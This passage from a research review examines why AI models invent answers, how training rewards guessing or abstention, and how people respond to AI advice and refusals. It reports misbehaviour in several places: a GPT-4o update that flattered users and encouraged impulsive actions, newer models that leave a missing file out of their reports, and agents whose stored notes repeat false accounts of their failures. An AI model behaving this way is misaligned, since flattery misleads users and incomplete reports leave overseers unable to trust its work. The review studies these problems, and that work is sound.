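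Such rates can also hide overcorrection. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that the usual scales treat zero as the best possible result, so they can't show when a model leans away from the user's opinion. On debate questions, Bhalla and Gligorić found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did lean away, scoring −0.35 when the user sounded certain. They then had the models consider what they would answer if the user held the opposite opinion. This cut Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.97 to 0.07 at medium certainty, but it moved Haiku's average further below zero.

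## Tests of whether models come to rely on answers they made up

An invented answer stays in the conversation after the user stops pressing for it. A language model can't form a false memory of that answer in quite the way a witness who was forced to answer can, because its weights don't change during a conversation. But it processes its own earlier words again with every reply, and some systems save those words for later conversations.

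A model that has to invent a pain score of 6 may use the same number ten minutes later for several reasons, and the user would see the same repeated number in each case. The model may treat the 6 as something the user or a document supplied, which would be the closest match to a witness's source confusion. It may stick to the 6 because that was its own answer. Or it may use any statement in the conversation as evidence, whoever wrote it.

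### Telling its own words from the user's

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a human test of it for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. For some word pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second, and for others it received only the first and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether the second word had been given or was its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

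When asked immediately, every model correctly identified all of its own words. Mistakes about given words mostly followed copying errors, in which the model wrote a different word from the one it had received, so a model that then claimed the word as its own was partly right.

In a second experiment, the models finished a block of 5 or 10 pairs of each kind before the questions about sources began. They now correctly identified the source of 76% of the given words but only 38% of their own, attributing the other 62% to the experimenters. Witnesses make the same kind of error when they are forced to answer and later remember what they made up as something they saw. People doing similar word-pair tasks also tend to err in this direction.

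However, most of these models were mainly giving a default answer rather than confusing particular words. They said "given" for 76% of the words that were given and 62% of those that weren't. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the experimenters in 376 of 400 runs. A witness who answered "I saw it" to every question would also misattribute inventions, but that wouldn't show a false memory of each one. Only Llama 3.3 70B clearly distinguished the two sources after the delay.

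Telling the models after each reply whether they were right evened out their accuracy, to about 57% for both kinds of word. Average accuracy was also about 57% without feedback, so feedback reduced the bias but didn't make the models more accurate overall. Results varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B did worse than chance with feedback, as if it had swapped the two labels. Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate in the shorter test, but it was now usually more confident in its wrong judgements than in its right ones (AUROC 0.34).

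This feedback was truthful, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a questioner approves a made-up answer. The models were also free to choose any new word, which is different from making up a fact. Ranjan and colleagues kept the software's default limit on how much text each model could take in. If that limit cut off the start of the longer conversations, some models were guessing about words that were no longer in their input.

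### Sticking to an earlier answer

Llama's result shows that a model can keep track of which words were its own, but a model may still rely on those words too much. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B became more confident in its choice of latitude, and changed it less often, when its first answer was visible. The effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment but told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

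Gemma relied on the answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own, which points to a tendency toward consistency. Source confusion can't easily explain this result, because a model that mistook its own answer for outside information should rely on it at least as much when the prompt attributes it to an outside source.

A second control makes it less likely that Gemma kept its first answers because it relies more on text in the conversation than on knowledge stored in its weights. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the first answer and the facts needed to check it were in the same text. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when its first answer was shown (17.2% of trials) as when it was hidden (33.2%).

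These questions had right answers. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) came closer to testing invented answers in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They asked four open models hard research questions without giving them any documents, and kept the questions that each model got wrong. They then asked each question again with the model's wrong answer already in the conversation. The answer appeared as a confident earlier reply by the model in one version and as a tentative one in another. In a third, the user claimed to be certain of the answer and asked the model to confirm it.

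The researchers also varied the passages that came with the question. "Neutral" passages were on the topic but didn't contain the right answer, so abstaining was usually the best response. With these passages, adding a confident earlier reply to the conversation lowered Gemma 4 31B's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points. Without an earlier reply, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. When the confident reply was added, Gemma repeated the wrong answer from that reply on 160 of those questions and gave a different wrong answer on 31.

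Having apparently answered once made Gemma less likely to decline, even though nobody was demanding an answer at that point. Withdrawing a demand for an answer may therefore not restore a model's tendency to abstain.

The insisting user had the opposite effect on two other models. With neutral passages, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss-120b and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Pagadala and colleagues warn against concluding that models trust their own earlier words more than a user's, because the speaker and the wording changed together. Only the user asked for confirmation, and a model that replied that it couldn't confirm the claim counted as abstaining.

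The comparison between confident and tentative replies is cleaner, because the speaker and the answer stayed the same. The table shows how often the models repeated the old wrong answer, as a share of the times they gave a definite answer at all:

| Model | Tentative reply, neutral passages | Confident reply, neutral passages | Confident reply, passages with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.5% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
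| gpt-oss-120b | 52.7% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35.4% | 65.9% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 65.7% | 90.1% | 27.6% |

Some of this repetition would have happened anyway, since each model had already produced the same wrong answer without help. But removing "I'm not sure" from the earlier reply made all four models more likely to repeat the wrong answer. Three of them almost always abandoned it when the passages contained the right answer. Nemotron often didn't, and its accuracy with those passages fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. A model asked an unanswerable question never gets a passage containing the right answer, so the results with neutral passages better indicate what it would do.

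In a smaller comparison, Pagadala and colleagues put the same tentative sentence in either the model's turn or the user's, then let two of the models search for evidence. On average the speaker made no difference, though the 95% confidence interval ran from −6 to 6 points. Qwen3.5 adopted the wrong answer more often when it was in the user's turn, and Nemotron more often when it was in the model's own turn. These results suggest that the consistency effect in Gemma 3 may not be general, but they don't refute it, since the models, the task and the wording all differed.

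Fanous and colleagues report in *SycEval* that sycophantic behaviour persisted in 78.5% of cases, but this is little evidence that models that gave in went on using the user's answer. *FIGS* (2026), a later paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that each *SycEval* test was a single rebuttal with no further dialogue. Fanous and colleagues called the behaviour persistent if it changed at most once along a series of four such rebuttals.

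They compared the 78.5% with a baseline of 50%, the rate coin flips would give, because 8 of the 16 possible series have at most one change. That baseline is too low for a model that usually yields. If a model gave in to each rebuttal with an independent probability of 90%, about 82% of its series would count as persistent. The observed rate was also nearly the same whether the rebuttal followed an answer from the model (79.3%) or stood alone (77.7%). The figure therefore shows that models respond similarly to different rebuttals, but it is weak evidence of what they do after yielding.

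### False accounts in stored memory

A model's mistake can outlast the conversation if the system stores it. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied agents that write a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt at a task and receive their notes at the next attempt. In a simulated household, the agent was told only that it had failed, so having to write the note put it under pressure to give a cause it often had no way of knowing.

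They analysed existing logs of agents that ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced notes, at least half of the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct instructions appeared at the start of every attempt.

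This looks more like a witness's false memory than anything in the single-conversation tests does, because the agent kept acting on a false account even though it could see the correct information. But it isn't clear that the agent invented the account. If the tomato came from an example elsewhere in its prompt, the agent had mixed up two tasks. That would be a kind of source confusion, but it would have happened when the agent wrote the first note, before it had any memory of its own to misread.

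Dixit and colleagues tested whether the notes did harm by rerunning the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It failed the other 14 within the ten attempts allowed. They report that no original run succeeded within ten attempts, but their results table lists ten of those 14 tasks as having taken nine or fewer in the original runs. If the table is right, wiping the memory may have hurt more often than it helped, even though the notes were wrong.

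The newer GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its notes, so this error may now be rare. It still solved only two of the tasks. The researchers also had a program pick out the failed actions and give them to the GPT-3.5 agent before it wrote its note. The share of notes naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three tasks. Part of that rise was inevitable because the new prompt restated the task and told the agent to name exact objects.

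Stored memory can also make a claim look more certain than it was, even when the model that uses it makes no mistake. Several commercial products save conversations by having a language model rewrite them as short facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations containing a casual, tentative remark about what someone was allowed to access. Both turned the remark into a flat statement every time, while a store that kept the original wording did not.

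Stored memories can lead an agent to approve requests wrongly even when nobody has planted a falsehood. In one test, a person had held a senior role but had since lost it, and the memory store never received the correction. An agent using the stored memory wrongly approved 69% of the person's requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction was in the same conversation, both products recorded it and the agent approved none. Each condition had only 16 requests, and Kwon wrote the conversations for the test, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in real use.

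Kwon also put different versions of a false claim directly into the prompts of five models. An unhedged version led every model to approve 81% of requests. Adding "probably" cut this to between 0% and 40%. Saying that the claim came from a user made little difference to four of the models. These agents responded much more to how confidently the claim was worded than to who had supplied it. The source may have mattered so little because they, unlike Gemma with its latitudes, had no other information to rely on.

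The same thing happens when a police officer records a witness's guess as plain "knee". The record no longer shows that anyone was unsure, so the later model's mistake isn't confusion about the source. Keeping the hedge helps only if the model takes it into account. When the store kept the original wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped approving the requests, but the other four models approved as many as before. Telling the product to preserve tentative wording in its summaries cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10%, and statements that were originally confident remained usable.

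### Separating source confusion from consistency

The remarks in Kwon's study came from users, and the earlier replies in the search-agent study weren't forced. An experiment on forced answers could start from De and Pavuluri's neutral sentences, which contain no information about pain. The researchers would first require the model to give a pain score. Later they would ask it for something that depends on the score, such as how urgently the patient needs a doctor, and tell it that it may now abstain.

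The researchers would replace the model's score with a random one in half of the conversations, so they could tell whether the model relies on its earlier score or just tends to give the same one. A model that gives a score of 5 in 60% of new conversations will often give 5 again without relying on its earlier answer.

The researchers would then put the same score, worded identically, in the model's own turn, the user's turn, or a stored note that names no source. Some conversations would keep the demand for a guess and others would omit it. At the end, the researchers would ask the model where the score came from.

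If the model is just being consistent, it should rely on the score most when the score appears in its own turn, and it should correctly attribute the score to itself. If it treats any confident text as evidence, it should matter little who states the score and a lot whether the score is hedged. If it has confused the source, it should attribute the score to the patient, and rely on the score most in the conversations where it makes that mistake. To test whether the mistake causes the reliance, the researchers could remind the model that it had guessed. A model that had confused the source should then go back to abstaining, while one that was just being consistent should change much less, because it had already correctly identified the score as its own.

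## Training: how answering comes to be rewarded

A model will abstain only if its training has made that response likely, and much of the usual training makes it less likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that pretraining makes such errors likely, and that the tests developers use to compare models help these errors persist.

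### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

Suppose a model has learned from error-free text that a date often follows a name and the words "was born on", but the text never included a particular person's birthday. Pretraining pushes the model to match the probabilities in the text, so the best it can do is spread its guesses over 365 dates and be wrong 364 times in 365. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the text would make the model abstain sometimes, but it would still have to produce dates about as often as the text does.

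Kalai and colleagues generalize this by comparing writing with a yes-or-no task. They divide plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Half the items in the task are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. To turn the model into a classifier, they count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They then prove that

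$$\text{rate of generated errors} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{rate of misclassification} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The fraction is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their probability in the text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misclassifying. If the classifier passes a false statement, the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its weight in the task. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below the cut-off, nearly all of which are false.

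For arbitrary facts, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The bound is useful only with a lot of data, because it subtracts a correction of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. The correction is about 0.12 for a million examples, but for a thousand it is larger than 1, which makes the bound meaningless.

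This proof uses "calibration" in an unusual sense, which concerns how often the model writes particular statements, not the confidence it states. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors and would fail the condition on $\delta$, yet any confidence it stated could match its accuracy perfectly. The conclusion that errors are inevitable therefore applies only to a model that still imitates its training text.

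The theory also does not explain some familiar errors. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though publications tend to be mentioned many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, suggests that neural networks store such facts less reliably than a database would. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala had no notion of truth beyond what the source documents contain. The newer proof separates true statements from false ones, but it assumes that the training text has no errors.

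### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers could correct much of this in later training by rewarding models for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues think that standard benchmarks discourage developers from doing so. When a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know".

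Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. The table gives Kalai and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with a last column that subtracts the errors from the right answers:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
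| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first when no rule is stated, even though it makes far more errors. The last row also shows the effect of pressure to answer on GPT-5-mini. The instruction to guess added almost ten wrong answers for every additional right one.

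Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks to penalize errors and state the penalty in each question. Each prompt would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Stating the rule should let one model do well at every threshold, by guessing when errors carry little or no penalty and answering "I don't know" more often as the penalty rises.

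To see whether such scoring would favour a more careful model, they added a simple safeguard to four models. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows average points per question:

| Model | No rule stated, errors cost 0 | With safeguard | Penalty of 1 stated and applied | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
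| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every score under ordinary marking and raises every score under the penalty. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the models are told about it. When the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

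The models still guessed too much even when told the penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The small models Moon tested also hardly responded to a stated payoff. A scoring rule can reward honest abstention, but the model still needs a way to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

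Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that users rarely state a threshold. A developer could train a model that behaves well when a prompt mentions penalties but still guesses in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful hedges and treats all errors as equally serious, whether the model gets an acronym wrong or the load limit for a lift.

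Another weakness is that the argument shows an incentive exists but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on this test, so leaderboards can't be the only influence on developers. Sadi and colleagues note that the account predicts their finding that models given incomplete questions mostly guess and don't mark their guesses. But they measured only behaviour, and other kinds of training could produce the same result.

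### Rewards for sounding sure

Benchmarks affect whether a model answers, and the reward models that developers train on human preferences can also affect how sure it sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to replies and graded them with existing reward models. These tended to favour high confidence regardless of the reply's quality. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model will raise a model's stated confidence even if the model learns nothing new.

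They tried two remedies on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One trained the reward model to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusted each reward based on whether the reply scored above or below a running average. Both reduced calibration error and kept general performance close to that of ordinary training.

Those models are now old, but the problem doesn't depend on human preferences. A program that checks only whether an answer is right gives the same reward to "Paris, I think" and "definitely Paris", so the model has no incentive to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind made calibration worse.

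Recent models' wording is still a poor guide to their accuracy. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in rewards can get past a developer's checks, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began rolling back three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

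The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings likely contributed to the problem, but their effect was not isolated from that of the other changes.

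The update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases did not include one for sycophancy, and it released the update. The users' approval was weak evidence of safety, because a reward that favours agreeable replies should also produce a model that people enjoy in a short trial.

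Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and run an early trial phase for users who opt in. The episode mainly illustrates pressure toward an answer. OpenAI's account gives no figures for invented answers or stated confidence, so it can't show whether the update also made the model express more confidence in answers it had no basis for.

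### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues added a penalty for misplaced confidence to the usual reward for being right. If a model states confidence $q$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y - (q-y)^2.$$

The squared penalty again makes it best for the model to state its true probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On an unanswerable question, where $p$ is about 0, an invented answer loses 0.81 points if the model states a confidence of 0.9 and nothing if it states 0.

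On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ordinary reinforcement learning left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a calibration error of 0.37. A model that always claimed certainty but was right 63% of the time would have the same error. The new reward cut the error to 0.03 with almost no change in accuracy, and it also improved calibration on other sets of questions.

This reward addresses confidence and leaves the number of wrong answers to other methods, since the model still gives an answer every time.

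### Rewarding abstention, and what it costs

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. Across four sets of knowledge questions, the trained models hallucinated 28.9% less than models trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward.

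Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, provide a less favourable test. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a stated threshold $\tau$. A right answer earned $1-\tau$, a wrong one lost $\tau$ and an abstention earned 0, which is Kalai's scoring on a different scale. The table converts their results on new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, into outcomes per 100 questions:

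| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty matches the stated threshold | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty always the same | 31.9 | 14.4 | 53.7 |
| Original model, answers filtered by its calibrated confidence | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Original model, answers filtered by a trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

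The version in the second row, which scored best of the four trained with reinforcement learning, gave up about 24 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile here, where the penalty for an error is between about 2 and 6 times the reward for a right answer, though it wouldn't be for someone brainstorming quiz answers. Even under this scoring, the version averaged 0.009, barely above the 0 that a model gets for never answering, and the other three scored below 0.

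Scoring errors and abstentions differently still worked better than scoring them the same. In an earlier round of the project, Terven and colleagues compared a reward that included penalties with one that gave 0 to both errors and abstentions. With the penalties, Qwen3-14B scored 0.17 points per question higher on TriviaQA and 0.31 higher on NQ-Open.

But the models learned little about adjusting to the stakes. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points, and by 2.2 points in the version whose penalty had never varied in training. One possible reason lies in how reinforcement learning compares replies. The model samples a group of $n$ replies to a question, and training strengthens those that earn more than the others:

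$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Every answer, right or wrong, receives the same deduction of $\tau$ from its reward. If all the replies in the group are answers, the deduction cancels out of $A_i$ and the training signal is the same at every threshold. Only groups that mix answers with abstentions can teach the model how heavily errors are penalized.

The automatic grading may also have caused some needless abstention. It counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed wording, and a model penalized for the wording of right answers learns to withhold things it knows. In a check of 150 selected replies, a human reviewer with AI assistance accepted 40 that the program had marked wrong.

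The selector in the last row, a separately trained copy of the model, estimates how likely a proposed answer is to be right and shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. It kept more right answers and let through fewer wrong ones than the best reinforcement learning version. The two methods used different amounts of training data, so these practical results don't show which method has more potential.

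### Training a model to report its own failings

A developer can also keep the reward for answers unchanged and separately reward the model for reporting honestly on them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 write a report after each reply, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and its score didn't affect the reward for the reply, so the model lost no reward by admitting a guess.

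Across tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure combines how often the model broke its instructions with how often it then failed to confess. If it had broken them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

The model often confessed honestly even before this training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly. Confessions don't improve the original reply, and they can't reveal errors the model can't detect. They would help most with answers like GPT-5.2's forced pain scores, where the model already gives low confidence when asked.

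### More "I don't know" without less knowledge

A rise in abstention doesn't always mean that a model has become better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The speaker believed themselves incapable in one version of the reactions and capable in another. They then gave the models trained on each version multiple-choice factual questions with "I don't know" as an added option.

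On questions that both versions answered correctly without an "I don't know" option, Llama 3.1 8B gave that option, when it was available, an average probability of 9.8% after the "incapable" training and 3.1% after the "capable" training. The figures were 20.3% and 3.6% for Qwen3 8B, and 14.7% and 3.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies, so the models weren't just repeating it. The training changed how readily they declined but left their knowledge about the same, and all the extra abstention on these questions was needless.

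Stated confidence fell too, by between 0.7 and 2.3 points on a nine-point scale. The effect on yielding to pushback was much less consistent. In three training runs of Llama, the "incapable" version was 11 to 47 percentage points more likely to change its answer after an objection, but training on beliefs about being worthless or unlovable had similar effects. In Qwen and Gemma, yielding hardly changed. The tendencies to decline and to give way can therefore change separately, so a developer who trains a modest-sounding character needs to test for both.

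### Does the training carry over?

Training often fails to spread when developers want it to, even though in Wu and colleagues' result it spread further than anyone would want. When Terven and colleagues moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open without refitting anything, the selector's answers were wrong 43.0% of the time, up from 14.5%. Every method they tried scored below a model that never answers. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.79, but the confidence estimate fitted to TriviaQA was misleading there.

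Anthropic has met the same difficulty when training models to behave well more generally. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on examples that closely resembled a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. The models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. It nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour on the same test, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

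This suggests that a model might learn more from explanations of why an invented answer harms the person relying on it than from thousands of trivia questions marked "I don't know". Nobody has shown this yet, because the experiments tested ethical conduct, not gaps in knowledge. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a good result on one kind of unanswerable question is limited evidence about other kinds.

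### What developers report about released models

Developers have begun to publish scores that count errors against a model. The report accompanying Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score", which Kalai and colleagues describe as giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, which fits the SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini.

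Models that invent fewer facts don't necessarily become more candid in other ways. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

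A model that doesn't mention a missing file isn't confabulating unless it also makes up what the file contained. But the omission still misleads, because a user who isn't told of a problem will assume there was none. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Companies that build on the same models outside Codex may have to add such instructions themselves.

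## Experiments with people who use AI, and what they imply for interfaces

A user who gets a made-up answer can still reject it and say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers wanted the AI's advice to be wrong, so they chose details that online text rarely mentions. The AI, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

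In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with recorded replies. This time, participants without AI declined 44% and those who could consult it declined 3%.

The other three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, also varied payment. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the share of questions with each outcome, first without AI and then with it. The share of wrong answers is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

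| Experiment | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17.3% → 1.4% | 27.6% → 10.0% | 55.1% → 88.6% |
| Study 2, paid | 21.1% → 1.8% | 33.4% → 17.3% | 45.5% → 80.9% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 31.7% → 1.7% | 27.8% → 10.5% | 40.5% → 87.8% |
| Study 3, paid | 40.7% → 7.8% | 26.9% → 16.0% | 32.4% → 76.2% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 34.5% → 1.2% | 27.1% → 7.2% | 38.4% → 91.6% |
| Study 4, paid | 39.3% → 7.1% | 27.1% → 14.3% | 33.6% → 78.6% |

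Some participants must have used the AI's suggestions in place of answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the first row, wrong answers rose by 33.5 percentage points, while refusals fell by 15.9 points and right answers by 17.6.

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI it was 75.9, although they got only 10% right. AI pushed participants toward an answer, but they were under no pressure to give one, since nobody penalized them for declining. This push raised both their errors and their confidence.

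Payment helped a little. Participants consulted the AI on 4.93 of the six questions when paid for accuracy and 5.44 when not, and those with AI got more answers right. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment, declining rose by 6 points with AI and 9 without. None of the three experiments supported the researchers' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining. The money at stake was small, but by the figures in the table, the average paid participant in Study 2 lost about 38 cents with AI and 7 cents without it.

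In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in a search engine. The rate at which people declined to answer fell about as much as when they had to ask for the advice.

These experiments can't show whether AI advice makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. Newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) all got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. People advised by one of these models might have done better by answering more often.

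Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' greater willingness to answer can't be sensible delegation, since the AI's advice was usually wrong. That goes too far, because participants couldn't have known it was wrong. Someone who believes that an AI is right about three-quarters of the time should answer, and should be about 75% sure, like the witness who trusts a detective who approves everything. The participants' mistake may have been what they believed about the AI, rather than how they acted on that belief.

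Two of the 18 suggestions in the recorded advice, a green turtle and a white football kit, match answers that the researchers listed as acceptable. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have got about 11% right, roughly the same as the unpaid participants with AI.

### How users react to refusals

If people rarely decline to give an answer once an AI has offered one, the model may have to decline for them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Right and made-up answers were equally common. Zero, two or four of the replies were refusals, depending on the group, and some groups saw a short reason with each refusal, such as that the AI had found conflicting information.

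On a five-point scale, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. Giving a reason raised this to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.41 when there were four, an increase that could be due to chance. In every group that saw both made-up answers and refusals, participants were more satisfied with the made-up answers, even though they rated them as less accurate than correct ones. A developer who trains a model on satisfaction ratings would therefore reward it for guessing.

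Refusals did not significantly lower participants' overall ratings of the system. People who strongly disliked uncertainty were the exception, and rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling right answers from made-up ones, so relaxing a model's standards for answering to please them would give more made-up answers to the users most likely to be misled.

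Nahar and colleagues also found that participants rated a system's definite answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. But half of the definite answers were right in every group, so the refusals didn't indicate that the other answers were more accurate. A fairer test would use a system that refuses mainly when it would have been wrong.

### How users react to hedges

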